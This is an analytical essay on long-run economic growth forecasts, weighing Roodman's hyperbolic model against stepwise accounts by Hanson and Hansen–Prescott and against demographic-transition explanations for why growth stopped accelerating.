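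Roodman avoided both steps in his own series. The relationship between income and population growth comes from a period when population growth was ceasing to limit income, so it may not hold for earlier periods. Goods also improved before 1800. De Long's incomes rise from $404 to $494 between 1 and 1000 CE, while the estimates Maddison published later fall slightly over the same period.

De Long's data end in 2000, so Roodman stopped his own series there to make the comparison fair.

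| Data used | Scale exponent (B) | Median explosion date |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred fit | 0.552 | 2047 |
| Old values shrunk | 0.492 | 2050 |
| Old values inflated | 0.616 | 2043 |
| Roodman's series, stopped at 2000 | 0.595 | 2031 |
| De Long's series, stopped at 2000 | 0.517 | 2022 |

Shrinking the old values makes early growth faster, so the growth rate has risen less since then and B is lower. Inflating them does the reverse. According to Davidson's summary, Roodman's checks move the date of explosive growth by less than five years. This is true of the tests that shrink and inflate old values, but using De Long's series moves the median explosion date by nine years, to a year that has already passed.

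The predicted explosion date depends far more on recent growth than on the size of the ancient economy. Stopping the series at 2000, which removes only the observations for 2010 and 2019 and starts the forecast from 2000, moves the median 16 years earlier. That is a larger shift than any of these changes to the ancient data produces. Output and population grew almost in step until 1500, and Roodman's fit to population alone has constants similar to those of the output fit. But its median explosion date is 2175, with a standard error of 48 years, presumably because births have fallen worldwide.

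The tests miss some important errors. They move all the old figures in the same direction, which largely preserves the shape of the series. For example, multiplying output by 2.72 in 10,000 BCE and by 2.12 in 1 CE changes the total growth between those dates by a factor of only 1.28. If the figure for 1 CE alone were half its true value, true growth would be twice the estimate before that date and half the estimate after it. None of the tests includes this kind of error, and they can't detect whether someone chose a figure because it fitted a curve.

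A stable explosion date also doesn't show that the curve describes the past correctly. Davidson thinks the data are poor enough that growth could have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600 CE. Roodman's equation would still predict an explosion from such a history, because growth in those centuries was much slower than growth today.

### Garfinkel's case against steady acceleration

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) tested the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. This is Kremer's version of hyperbolic growth, with B equal to 1. Garfinkel compared it with the view that growth rose once, in the centuries around the industrial revolution, and had shown no long upward trend before then. He argued that the evidence can't rule out the second view.

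His first objection was that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE seem to derive from "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier. Kremer and Roodman both took their figures for this period from McEvedy and Jones, so the objection applies to both.

Garfinkel then fitted this equation to the population figures:

growth rate = a · P^b

Here b corresponds to B, so b = 0 again means exponential growth. He began with the earliest figures and added later ones step by step. Until the data reached about 1750, b was not significantly greater than 0, but was significantly less than 1. With data up to 1700, the 95% interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

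The result depended on how he treated the uneven spacing of the data. When he weighted each observation by the number of years it covered, b was significantly above 0 for most of the period. But this came mostly from one observation, the growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, when farming began. Without it, b was again not significantly above 0 until around the industrial revolution.

Kremer's full series gives a b close to 1, but Garfinkel showed that this is weak evidence about growth before industrialization. If population had not grown at all before 1700 and had then grown by a steady 2% a year, the regression would still give a b significantly greater than 0, because growth would have been higher when population was higher. A positive b over the whole of history is therefore consistent with a single jump in the growth rate.

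He also looked at archaeological studies that estimate regional populations from the number of human remains, charcoal deposits and other finds dated to each period. Most of their graphs show a short burst of growth, which the studies often attribute to the start of intensive farming. Many then show a flat or falling population. Average growth over the millennia containing these bursts was about as fast as the usual estimates for 1 to 1500 CE. This is evidence against a steady rise, but Garfinkel relied on published graphs and ran no statistics of his own. He later gave a one-in-three chance that these data were almost useless for choosing between the two views.

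Roodman replied in the post's discussion that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B was 1, while a forecaster needs to know whether B is above 0, because any positive value makes the curve reach infinity in finite time. Rejecting a B of 1 shows only that Kremer's estimate was too high. Garfinkel called the criticism completely valid and explained that he had begun by testing whether B was 1 and had only partly rewritten the document around whether it was above 0.

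The correction weakens Garfinkel's statistical result considerably. Roodman's own estimate for population is about half of Kremer's 1.03, close to the top of Garfinkel's interval of −0.2 to 0.5. That interval is consistent with both constant growth and a hyperbola only slightly weaker than Roodman's, so the figures before 1700 can't distinguish between them.

Roodman also objected that Garfinkel had not said how much random variation his hypothesis allowed, so it was unclear what would refute it. Garfinkel accepted this too, and proposed a clear test, though it requires perfect population data, which nobody has. Given such data from 5000 BCE to 1700 CE and a realistic treatment of randomness, b should not be significantly below 0.5.

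The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who defended continuous acceleration, explained that much of the evidence for acceleration between the farming and industrial revolutions depends on the population estimate for 1 CE. If population grew fivefold between 1 and 1700 CE, the same growth rate would have produced about a 13,000-fold increase in the ten millennia before 1 CE. Starting from 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, that gives 52 billion in Roman times, so growth must have been slower before 1 CE than after it. But if the estimate for 1 CE is too low, and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold increase and 400 million people in 1 CE, which is high but not absurd. Yet McEvedy and Jones defended the estimate for 1 CE by its fit to a curve.

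Christiano accepted that the figure could be wrong by enough to remove this evidence, but he still thought continuous acceleration was the better starting assumption, because it is simpler and because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data improve. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries would also look like acceleration. He added that even the later data are weak, since as late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. The rise after 1500 may also owe much to the one-time arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas.

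Some evidence for the feedback loop doesn't depend on world totals. Kremer compared five regions that had been isolated from each other and found that their technological ranking in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. If the two rankings were unrelated, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 120. Davidson counts this in favour of the theory but notes other possible explanations, such as Eurasia having more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia. Roodman considered fitting his equation to separate regions, which would have provided independent tests, but decided the data were too sparse because the atlas has only seven dates for the Americas up to 1500.

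By the end of the exchange, the participants largely agreed about the data. Christiano provisionally accepted that the data are too poor to show whether growth was accelerating before the industrial revolution. Roodman said that growth may be best described as coming in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are over. Garfinkel said that a one-off transition was about as plausible as a noisy hyperbola. They still disagreed about starting assumptions. Christiano gave more weight to simplicity, and Garfinkel gave more to historians' accounts of how differently farming and industrial economies work.

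In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, who commissioned Davidson's report, considers what would follow if Garfinkel were right. He calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth. If better data ruled acceleration out, he writes, Roodman's extrapolation would need replacing, but Karnofsky's own conclusions about explosive growth would still look about right, with somewhat weaker arguments. His other reasons for them include growth theory and the possibility of another jump like the industrial revolution. His position is consistent, but it means the ancient figures contribute only modestly to his forecast.

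### Dropping the early data

If the old figures are this unreliable, a forecaster might leave them out. Davidson tried this by refitting Roodman's equation to series starting in 10,000 BCE, 2000 BCE, 1 CE, 1000, 1300, 1600 and 1800. Every version predicted explosive growth eventually, but shorter series gave later dates because the slowdown since 1950 makes up more of their data. The chance of explosive growth by 2100 stayed above 50% only when the series started in 1300 or earlier.

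The forecast therefore holds without any data from before 1300, so doubts about the population of 10,000 BCE don't undermine it. But this also means that the forecast requires only one period of acceleration, between 1300 and the twentieth century. Garfinkel's single transition happened in the same period, so the result can't show that the transition was part of a longer trend.

A forecaster who discards early data as unreliable has little reason to keep the data from 1300 to 1800. Modern censuses began in the late eighteenth century, and Garfinkel describes population figures for most of the world as guesswork up to 1800. On reliability alone, 1800 is a better place to start, and it gives a later forecast. Treating the 1300 cut-off as a sufficient test while ignoring the 1800 one would therefore favour an early explosion.

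However, a fit that begins in 1800 leaves out the slow growth before 1500 along with the bad numbers. Nobody in the dispute doubts that growth was far slower then than it has been since, even if the exact figures are worthless. Omitting this fact gives the recent slowdown more influence than the full history justifies.

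## Reading the same history as a few separate jumps

Output estimates before about 1500 are too poor to show whether growth rose gradually or stayed low until a sudden change. A forecaster can therefore describe the same history as long periods of steady growth separated by jumps to a much faster rate. On this reading, steady growth since 1900 is normal, and the question for this century is whether another jump is coming.

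### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted such steps to world output since 2 million BCE. Karnofsky, in Cold Takes, calls the paper the main attempt he knows of to explore whether growth could jump again.

A growth mode is a way of producing things that grows at its own constant rate. Hanson's simplest equation adds four of them together:

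Y(t) = c₁·2^(t/D₁) + c₂·2^(t/D₂) + c₃·2^(t/D₃) + c₄·2^(t/D₄)

Here Y is world output, t is time, D is a mode's doubling time and c is its size at the starting date. A fast mode can start too small to affect the total and still eventually overtake the others. Total output grows at close to the rate of the largest mode, so its growth rate rises in steps.

The fit needed one mode that Hanson could not identify, with a doubling time of 58 years. It seemed to be there only to make the change from farming to industry gradual enough. He therefore tried a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula, which combines an old mode x and a new mode y like this:

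(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the simple sum. A higher value makes the switch sharper, and a value near zero makes it very slow. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and at 0.094 for the change to industry, which he thought had complemented farming. He preferred this version to the simple sum.

| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Largest mode from | Doubling time, CES | Largest mode from |
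|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unidentified | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The average error was 1.8% for the simple sum and 1.7% for the CES version, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But each stepped version has eight parameters to the hyperbola's three, so the stepped versions would probably fit better even if growth had followed a noisy curve.

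The estimate for hunting depends almost entirely on two population figures, about ten thousand people in 2 million BCE and 4 million in 10,000 BCE. Growth from the first to the second takes 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years. Hanson used De Long's output series but replaced its oldest population figures with the ten thousand and with half a million around 750,000 BCE. The half million comes from the paper in which Roodman found an apparent arithmetic error, and correcting it would give more people than the series has in 10,000 BCE. The ten thousand comes from genetic evidence, which, as he notes, concerns the breeding population from which modern people descend, not everyone alive at the time.

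Taken literally, the simple sum implies that industry already existed two million years ago and has doubled every 15 years since. At that rate, industry's output in 1 CE would have been about 10³⁸ times smaller than in 1903, far less than one person produces. Hanson suggests, more believably, that a new mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.

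### Projecting the next mode

Hanson assumed that the next growth mode would resemble past ones in how much faster it grew than the one before it and in how much output rose before it arrived.

In the CES version, farming doubled about 250 times faster than hunting, and industry about 145 times faster than farming. Hanson got a third ratio from animal evolution. Over the past 550 million years, the largest animal brain has doubled in size roughly every 34 million years, and hunting doubled about 150 times faster than brain size. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these three ratios gives a doubling time after the next jump of 1.3, 2.3 or 2.1 weeks.

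Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The precision comes from only three ratios, and one of them compares brains with economies, which he admits are not directly comparable. The simple sum fits the data almost as well and gives doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, which would not count as explosive.

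The projected dates vary just as much:

| Version, and what Hanson assumed would repeat | Dates from past human modes | Date from brain growth |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum, rise in total output | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| CES, rise in total output | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| CES, rise in the largest mode alone | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

Three of the seven dates from human modes had already passed when Hanson revised the paper in 2000. These included both CES dates in the second row. The CES model gave future dates only under a different assumption about what repeats.

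Hanson's conclusions also changed between versions. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an announcement posted in June 1998, he suggested that a new growth mode would arrive within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In the May 2000 revision, he changed the arrival to within a century and the doubling time to perhaps as short as two weeks. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he returned to a 15-year doubling time for industry, which means that industry grew only about 60 times faster than farming.

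Hanson tested the method by fitting it to data up to 1900. The simple sum then predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and in his series it grew 37-fold. The CES version predicted 22-fold growth because it put the changeover to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. The simple sum's success is impressive because its industrial mode was not yet the largest in 1900, although industrialization was well under way by then. Forecasting the next mode today is more like forecasting industry from data that end in 1700, which Hanson did not try.

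If the pattern continued through further modes, each would be much shorter than the last, and output would reach infinity at a finite date, as Roodman points out. In the CES version, output doubled 8.9 times under hunting before the growth rate rose by 7.9 doublings. Under farming, the figures were 7.6 and 7.2. A hyperbola with a scale exponent of about 0.9 has the same ratio of growth-rate doublings to output doublings, so Hanson's rule is in effect a steeper hyperbola than Roodman's, with the growth rate rising in steps.

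### A single transition

Most papers on very long-run growth, according to Davidson, emphasize one structural change around the industrial revolution. Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, built a model of this kind, which they published in its final form in 2002. People can produce the same good in two ways:

farm output = M · K^0.1 · N^0.6 · L^0.3

factory output = S · K^0.4 · N^0.6

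K is capital, N is labour and L is the fixed quantity of land. Farm productivity M rises by 3.2% and factory productivity S by 52% in each 35-year generation, whatever happens in the rest of the economy.

At first S is too low for factories to pay. Better farming raises output, but population grows equally fast, so wages stay level. A factory becomes profitable once

S > (r/0.4)^0.4 · (w/0.6)^0.6

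where r is the cost of renting capital and w is the wage. In the farming economy both are constant, so the right side stays fixed while S keeps rising, and the switch is inevitable. Within three generations, farms use less than 1% of labour and capital. Output per worker then approaches a steady growth rate of about 2% a year.

Hansen and Prescott set factory productivity growth to match growth since the Second World War. They included no third technology, so growth in their model cannot jump again. This modeling choice is not evidence that further jumps are impossible. Adding a third technology with faster productivity growth could produce another transition in the same way.

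Their evidence for two regimes doesn't depend on estimates of world population. English real wages in 1264 were the same as the average for 1750–1800, while British output per hour rose 22-fold between 1780 and 1989. The value of American farmland fell from 88% of annual output in 1870 to 9% in 1990, as expected if production had come to depend less on land. But level wages before 1800 also fit the smooth reading, in which extra output supported a larger population. This evidence shows that living standards began to rise, but not whether population growth had already been speeding up.

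### Evidence that could separate the readings

The readings differ much more about this century than about the past. Roodman's curve has a median explosion date of 2047. Hansen and Prescott's model gives 2% growth in output per worker indefinitely. Hanson's simple sum gives steady growth of 4.7% unless a new mode appears. As an illustration, Hanson supposed that a new mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks became noticeable in 2041. Within six years, output would grow by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

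The speed of the industrial revolution is evidence for separate jumps. Growth was faster than Roodman's smooth model predicted during that period and slower than it predicted after 1960, and a single jump between two steady growth rates would produce both errors. If the model were right, a series of 35 observations would have about a 3% chance of containing three in a row above the 90th percentile of its predictions, as happened in 1820, 1870 and 1913. This is moderate evidence against the model, but not necessarily against a smooth trend, because Roodman's equation treats shocks as independent. A smooth trend with shocks that last for generations could fit the same data.

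Income per person changed even more abruptly. When Roodman fits his equation to world income per person, he gets a scale exponent of 1.7, and the typical simulated history explodes by 6600 BCE. He attributes the poor fit to how suddenly growth accelerated. He also warns that the equation suits income per person less well than total output, because it leaves out population.

A fair statistical comparison would fit both readings to the same data, allow both the same kind of randomness and penalize extra parameters. Hanson compared his steps with a hyperbola that had no random shocks, and Roodman compared his curve only with growth around a single constant average. Even a fair comparison might not show which reading is better, because the data before 1500 are poor.

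Recent growth is clearer evidence against Hanson's preferred version. Davidson points out that growth in this version keeps rising to about 12% a year even without a new mode, because the change to industry is only half complete. The formula gives nearly 6% for 2026, while the UN forecasts 2.5%. Hanson's data include De Long's allowance for new and better goods, which added an average of 0.7 percentage points a year between 1800 and 2000. Adding that to the UN figure still gives only 3.2%.

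A new mode might also be visible before it affects total growth. Hanson noted that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. But a faster mode would give less warning. A mode that starts at a billionth of the economy needs about 30 doublings to match the rest, which takes 60 years if it doubles every two years but only 16 months if it doubles every 2.3 weeks. So the absence of early signs is good evidence against a moderately fast mode arriving soon, but almost no evidence against a very fast one arriving in 2041.

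### The ignorance story

Davidson's "ignorance story" is the view that we should trust neither an extrapolation of steady growth nor one of acceleration. On this view, we don't know why growth rose over the last 10,000 years, or why income per person in the frontier economies has grown steadily for 150 years, so we shouldn't rule out another rise in growth. Davidson thinks anyone who accepts Hanson's steps should take this view, because there are too few past steps to reveal a pattern in their timing.

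He considers the objection that nobody can see what would cause another jump, and answers that people in 1600 could not have foreseen industrial production either. Economists have also already proposed mechanisms for faster growth, including Hanson's model of machine labour. Davidson adds that world growth first passed 0.3% a year in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so anyone who had ruled out unprecedented growth would have been wrong both times.

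This is a good argument against a probability of zero, but it doesn't say how far above zero to go. Someone who predicted no jump in the coming century would have been right in nearly every century so far. One way to get a number is to count the two jumps in Hanson's preferred version, to farming and to industry, and assume that jumps continue at the same average rate until 2100:

| What the forecaster counts | Chance of another jump by 2100 |
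|---|---|
| Two jumps in 2 million years | 0.007% |
| Two jumps in the 12,000 years since 10,000 BCE | 1.2% |
| Two jumps in about 26 doublings of output | 19% |

The last row assumes growth of 2.5% a year, which would double output another 2.6 times by 2100. All three answers come from the same two events. The choice between counting years and counting doublings depends on whether the size of the economy matters, which is the main point in dispute. Giving equal weight to the last two rows would yield about 10%, but this is the chance of a jump of any size, and the growth rate would have to rise about tenfold to be explosive.

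Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth without AI that can replace human workers at 2%, though he says 5–10% could be reasonable. The 2% partly reflects ignorance, but he chose a figure that low because he gives substantial weight to theories in which economic growth accelerated only because population growth did.

### Judging the choice by the four questions

Historians can document the spread of farms and factories without using estimates of world output, so the past jumps have independent support. Hanson's rule for predicting the next jump lacks that support. He estimated its size and timing from two or three cases, and the predicted dates moved by decades when he changed his assumptions about what would repeat. Hansen and Prescott set their model's final growth rate to match the recent record, so the model provides no additional evidence that growth will stay steady.

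A forecaster who rejects Hanson's projection because it depends on two transitions can't consistently use the same two to conclude that there will never be a third. Anyone who cites his weeks-long doubling time in support of an explosion should also mention the dates of 1976 and 1996.

Hanson's preferred version made a testable prediction about growth after 2000, which has so far failed. A model with only one transition is also testable, since a lasting rise in growth would count against it. The ignorance story is compatible with any outcome, so a forecaster can use it to argue against certainty but not to choose between 1% and 19%.

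## Adjusting for the demographic transition

In the equation behind Roodman's curve, growth in every period comes from the same feedback loop: more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. For most of history, extra food meant more surviving children, but in rich countries higher income now goes with fewer births. This change, the demographic transition, is the best-developed explanation of why growth stopped accelerating. If the loop needs extra people and extra output no longer produces them, there is no reason to expect an explosion, even a later one, until something else takes the place of those people.

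### Kremer's model

Kremer's 1993 paper turned the loop into three equations, which Davidson sets out in this form:

Y = A · p^α · W^(1−α)

dA/dt = k · A^φ · p^λ

p = Y/ȳ

The first equation gives output Y from technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land W. Labour's share of output is α and land's is 1 − α. In the second equation, people produce new technology. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects further discovery, and λ describes how much additional people contribute to it. If λ is 1, doubling the population doubles the number of new ideas. The third equation keeps income per person at a subsistence level ȳ, so extra output supports more people.

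With W set to 1, the first and third equations together imply that technology always equals ȳ · p^(1−α). Substituting this into the second gives

population growth rate = constant · p^B, where B = λ − (1−α)(1−φ)

Kremer's simplest version sets λ and φ to 1, which makes the scale exponent B equal to 1, so the population growth rate is proportional to population. A lower φ reduces B, especially when land's share is large, because technology must then improve more to offset crowding on the same land.

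Kremer estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112, from data ending in 1960. Roodman notes that this was just before fertility began to fall worldwide. Stopping there is defensible because the model assumes that extra output goes into supporting more people, but the estimate doesn't cover the period after that assumption failed.

### Evidence from five isolated regions

Modern countries share inventions, so comparing them would not test the model. The economist Charles Jones wrote that Belgium's economy "does not grow solely or even primarily because of ideas invented by Belgians". Kremer therefore compared five isolated regions: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island between Australia and Tasmania. All five began with hunter-gatherers, and their technological ranking in 1500 matched their earlier ranking by population.

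The objection that Eurasia had better plants and animals for farming can be generalized, because the regions with the most people were also the largest. Large regions have more kinds of crops, climates and minerals, so the same ranking could appear even if population had no effect on invention. Flinders Island is also an odd case, since its inhabitants had died out thousands of years before 1500. Without it, four regions remain, and the chance of a perfect match between unrelated rankings rises from 1 in 120 to 1 in 24.

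Even taken at face value, the match shows only that more people produce more technology. We would see the same match whether φ was 0.5 or −3, so we can't use it to determine whether growth accelerates.

### Growth models with falling births

Economists added falling births to these models long before forecasters applied them to AI. According to Roodman, Ronald Lee published a model in 1988 in which population growth slows as technology advances. Kremer added a similar mechanism in the last part of his paper. Population growth eventually settles at a constant rate, and income per person then grows steadily instead of exploding.

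Jones modelled the decision to have children in a 2001 paper, which Davidson describes in detail. People divide their time between producing output, doing research and raising children, and each child takes a fixed amount of time. When people are very poor, higher income lowers the death rate and leaves more time for children, so population grows faster. Once wages are high, time spent on children costs more in lost earnings, so people have fewer children. The feedback loop breaks when rising income begins to slow population growth.

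In the long run, technology in Jones's model grows at the rate

λ · n/(1 − φ)

where n is the growth rate of population. With λ at 1 and φ at 0.5, population growth of 1% a year gives technology growth of 2%. This is a semi-endogenous growth model: steady growth depends on a growing number of researchers. But Jones set the lowest possible birth and death rates himself, and these determine n, so he assumed the steady growth at the end. He chose the φ of 0.5 by trying several values and keeping the one that seemed to fit history best. To reproduce the sudden rise in living standards around the industrial revolution, he also added jumps in the share of income paid to researchers, which stand for institutions such as patents.

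In a 2000 paper, Oded Galor and David Weil gave another reason for falling births. In their model, faster technological change makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and educate each one more. This speeds up growth at first because educated people have more ideas, but later the smaller population slows it down. Slower growth makes education less valuable, which raises births again, and the economy settles at a constant population and a constant rate of progress.

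In Galor and Weil's model, fertility should recover when growth slows, while in Jones's it stays low as long as income stays high. US income growth has slowed since about 2000, but fertility has kept falling worldwide, which favours Jones's model. Davidson also finds the Galor–Weil mechanism unconvincing, because the UN expects fertility to keep falling.

These economists proposed the mechanism to explain the past, not to push back a forecast of AI-driven growth. But they all wrote after births had fallen and growth had levelled off, so their models explain the slowdown but did not predict it.

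### When and where births fell

Davidson calls an input accumulable if higher output makes its quantity rise faster. He argues that population stopped being accumulable in developed countries around 1880. Since then, fertility has fallen there while income per person has risen, as data for Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States show. Extra output has made people richer and better educated rather than more numerous.

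Worldwide, fertility fell much later. Roodman cites UN figures of 4.97 births per woman in 1950–55 and 2.47 in 2015–20, and the average has fallen further since. These figures don't rely on gross world product (GWP) data, so they are separate evidence for the mechanism.

The timing fits only roughly. Growth in the frontier economies stopped accelerating around 1900, when children born in 1880 were starting work. But France's birth rate began to fall about a century before 1880, and the American rate fell through most of the nineteenth century, while income growth in both countries was still accelerating. A country's growth need not follow its own birth rate, because ideas cross borders, but these cases make 1880 an approximate date at best.

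The demographic explanation fits the world figures less well. Population growth peaked in 1963, and Davidson dates the slowdown in GWP growth from about 1970, when children born after the peak were still in primary school. Fewer births can't have reduced the number of workers or researchers by then, so something else must have started the slowdown, even if smaller generations later prolonged it.

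### The conditions in numbers

How much the feedback loop weakens without extra people depends on how much of production still responds to output. Davidson uses a simplified version of Roodman's theory with technology, capital, labour and a fixed amount of land. Let capital's share of output be 0.4, labour's 0.5 and land's 0.1. Research uses a fixed share of output, and its yield again depends on the research-returns parameter φA.

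As in the full theory, if output grows at a steady rate g, technology can grow steadily only at g/(1 − φA), and it must contribute 0.1g to output growth when capital and labour both grow in step with output. If labour grows independently, capital contributes 0.4g, which leaves 0.6g for technology and labour. Growth accelerates if technology alone contributes more than 0.6g.

| φA | Technology growth, as a multiple of g | Labour accumulable (remainder 0.1g) | Labour independent (remainder 0.6g) |
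|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | accelerates | accelerates |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | accelerates | accelerates |
| −0.67 | 0.60 | accelerates | borderline |
| −1.3 | 0.43 | accelerates | steady |
| −3 | 0.25 | accelerates | steady |
| −9 | 0.10 | borderline | steady |

If labour is accumulable, growth accelerates even when φA is −3, the value Roodman calculated from American research spending. But if labour grows independently, growth stops accelerating when φA is below −0.67. So for φA between −9 and −0.67, the demographic transition is enough to turn accelerating growth into steady growth.

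The steady rate depends on population growth, n:

g = 0.5 · n/(0.6 − 1/(1 − φA))

At φA = −1.3, output grows about three times as fast as population. If population grows 1% a year, output grows 3%, or 2% per person, which is close to the historical rate in frontier economies. At φA = −3, output grows only 1.4 times as fast as population.

The acceleration ended early because families chose to have fewer children, but the same formula shows that human births could not have produced explosive growth even without that choice. Jones's model limits births because parents have finite time and each child takes up some of it. The American population grew by 2.9% a year in the 1820s. If the whole world had kept up that rate, output would grow by about 9% a year at φA = −1.3 and 4% at −3. Output growth of 30% would require the population to grow by 10% or 21% a year, respectively, which is biologically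 impossible.

All this assumes that only capital and technology still respond to output. Education arguably does too, since richer parents and governments pay for more of it. In Roodman's full theory, capital, population and human capital each have a share of 0.3. Making only population independent of output leaves inputs with a combined share of 0.6 still responding to it, and the cut-off moves from −0.67 to −1.5. A φA of −1.3 would then be too high to stop the acceleration, but −3 would still stop it. Davidson's simplified version leaves out human capital, which is reasonable if education per person has a ceiling (nobody can study for an entire lifetime). But schooling was still expanding during the century that the argument has to explain.

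### Is the argument circular?

The demographic explanation therefore holds only if φA is below −0.67. Roodman's preferred long-run estimate is 0.2, and none of his four main fits puts φA below −0.67. At 0.2, capital and technology alone would have kept growth accelerating after 1880, whatever happened to births.

Davidson acknowledges this and gives two reasons for not applying 0.2 to the modern economy. First, growth has not accelerated for 120 years, which he considers strong evidence against such a high value. Second, the same method gives −1.3 when the data start in 1000 CE. He adds that the long-run estimate may include one-off improvements, such as better institutions for research and business.

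The first reason is circular if it has to support the demographic explanation on its own. That explanation of why growth stopped accelerating works only if φA is low, and the evidence that φA is low is that growth stopped accelerating. The missing acceleration shows that at least one of the value of 0.2, the assumption of independent labour and this model of research is wrong, but not which one.

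The φA estimate of −1.3 adds little support for the demographic explanation, because it comes from the same slowdown. Starting the fit in 1000 CE gives the twentieth century more influence and lowers the scale exponent to about 0.27, which Roodman's formula converts into φA. The formula assumes that every input, including labour, is accumulable. If the demographic explanation is right and labour stopped being accumulable in 1880, growth accelerated less afterwards for that reason. The formula would wrongly attribute the difference to harder research, which would make the −1.3 less reliable.

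The argument would no longer be circular if one-off improvements had raised the long-run estimate, but nobody has measured their contribution. Records of research spending are better evidence because they don't depend on fitting a curve to gross world product, but they also support a rival explanation of the slowdown.

### Did ideas become harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues found that American research effort has risen enormously since 1930, while the productivity growth it produced has not. This evidence also relies on the absence of acceleration, but it adds a measurement of research effort. If effort had stayed level, the same steady growth would have implied that research had not become harder.

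Bloom and colleagues estimate φ at about −2.1, but their φ is a different quantity from φA. They measured research effort by dividing spending by the wages of skilled workers, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could hire. Roodman's theory treats spending itself as the input to research, so he divided by consumer prices and got −3. Wages rose faster than prices, so spending measured his way grew more for the same result. Keeping technology growing at the same percentage rate after its level has doubled takes 8.6 (2^3.1) times as many researchers on the first measure, and 16 (2^4) times as much spending on the second.

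Davidson argues that growth stopped accelerating mainly because births fell, rather than because research became harder. He points out that in the models of Kremer and Jones, growth accelerates if labour is accumulable and is steady if labour grows independently, whether φ is 0.5 or about −2.

Putting numbers into Kremer's model shows that this depends on land. The table gives the scale exponent B with λ set to 1:

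| φ | Land's share 0.1 | Land's share one third |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| −2.1 | 0.69 | −0.03 |

Kremer's high estimate of land's share, based on sharecropping contracts, is one third. At that share, a φ of −2.1 would have prevented acceleration even while more food still led to more people. Since growth did eventually rise in farming economies, either land's share was lower or research was easier then than in the twentieth century. In an industrial economy, where land's share is small, Davidson's conclusion holds by a wide margin, and harder research alone would not have ended the acceleration.

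The result also depends on what research needs. In the models of Kremer and Jones, research needs people, so richer countries can't produce ideas faster without more researchers. Independent labour then gives steady growth at any φ below 1. In Roodman's theory, research needs money, and higher output can pay for more of it even if population stays the same. Suppose that his 0.2 was right for the long run and that φA then fell to −3:

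- If only births had fallen, growth would still have accelerated, because 0.2 is above −0.67.
- If only research had become harder, growth would still have accelerated, because −3 is above −9.
- With both changes, growth becomes steady.

In that case, the slowdown needed both causes, so neither can be singled out as the real one. The demographic transition is enough by itself only if φA was already below −0.67 in the nineteenth century, or if research depends mainly on the number of researchers. The second condition is plausible because much research spending goes to salaries, and a richer country that pays the same scientists more doesn't get more science.

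The timing can't settle the dispute. Birth records show when families became smaller, but the research data begin in 1930, a generation after frontier growth levelled off, so they show that research got harder during the twentieth century but not that this began around 1900. Falling births are therefore the better-documented cause, and harder research is a likely second one. The choice between them makes little difference to a forecast without AI, because growth doesn't accelerate while births stay low and φA stays near −3.

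### From a population explosion to a population peak

Roodman's fit to population alone gives a median explosion date of 2175. The fitted hyperbola still ends in an explosion despite falling births because his equation cannot represent a population that levels off. Even the 2175 date requires faster population growth than today's. With a scale exponent of about 0.5 and the actual growth rate of 0.83%, the explosion would be about 240 years away, and that time would lengthen as growth slowed further.

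The physicist Victor Yakovenko replaced the explosion with a peak. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found that a hyperbola fits world population from 1700 to 2000 and reaches infinity in 2030, close to the date that von Foerster and colleagues had calculated in 1960. Since population had fallen below that curve after 2000, he changed the formula to

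N = 263 / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

where N is population in billions and t is the year. Long before 2030, the 32 hardly matters and the formula is almost the original hyperbola. Near 2030, it keeps the bottom of the fraction above zero, so population reaches a maximum of 8.23 billion instead of infinity. Afterwards the fall mirrors the rise, and by 2062 population is back to its 1998 level of 5.8 billion.

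The peak comes from the formula, which doesn't include births. Yakovenko suggests that growth can't keep accelerating once it changes the world within a human lifetime, and notes that twice 32 years is about a lifetime. But this would justify a limit on the growth rate, and under such a limit population could also level off or keep growing slowly. He considered another formula in which population levels off, but rejected it because it fitted the data less well.

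His forecast already looks wrong. The UN medium projection for 2026 is 8.3 billion people, above his predicted maximum. Part of the gap may come from his use of World Bank figures, which are slightly lower. That difference is less likely to explain the gap in growth rates, since his formula gives about 0.4% for 2026, less than half the projected 0.83%.

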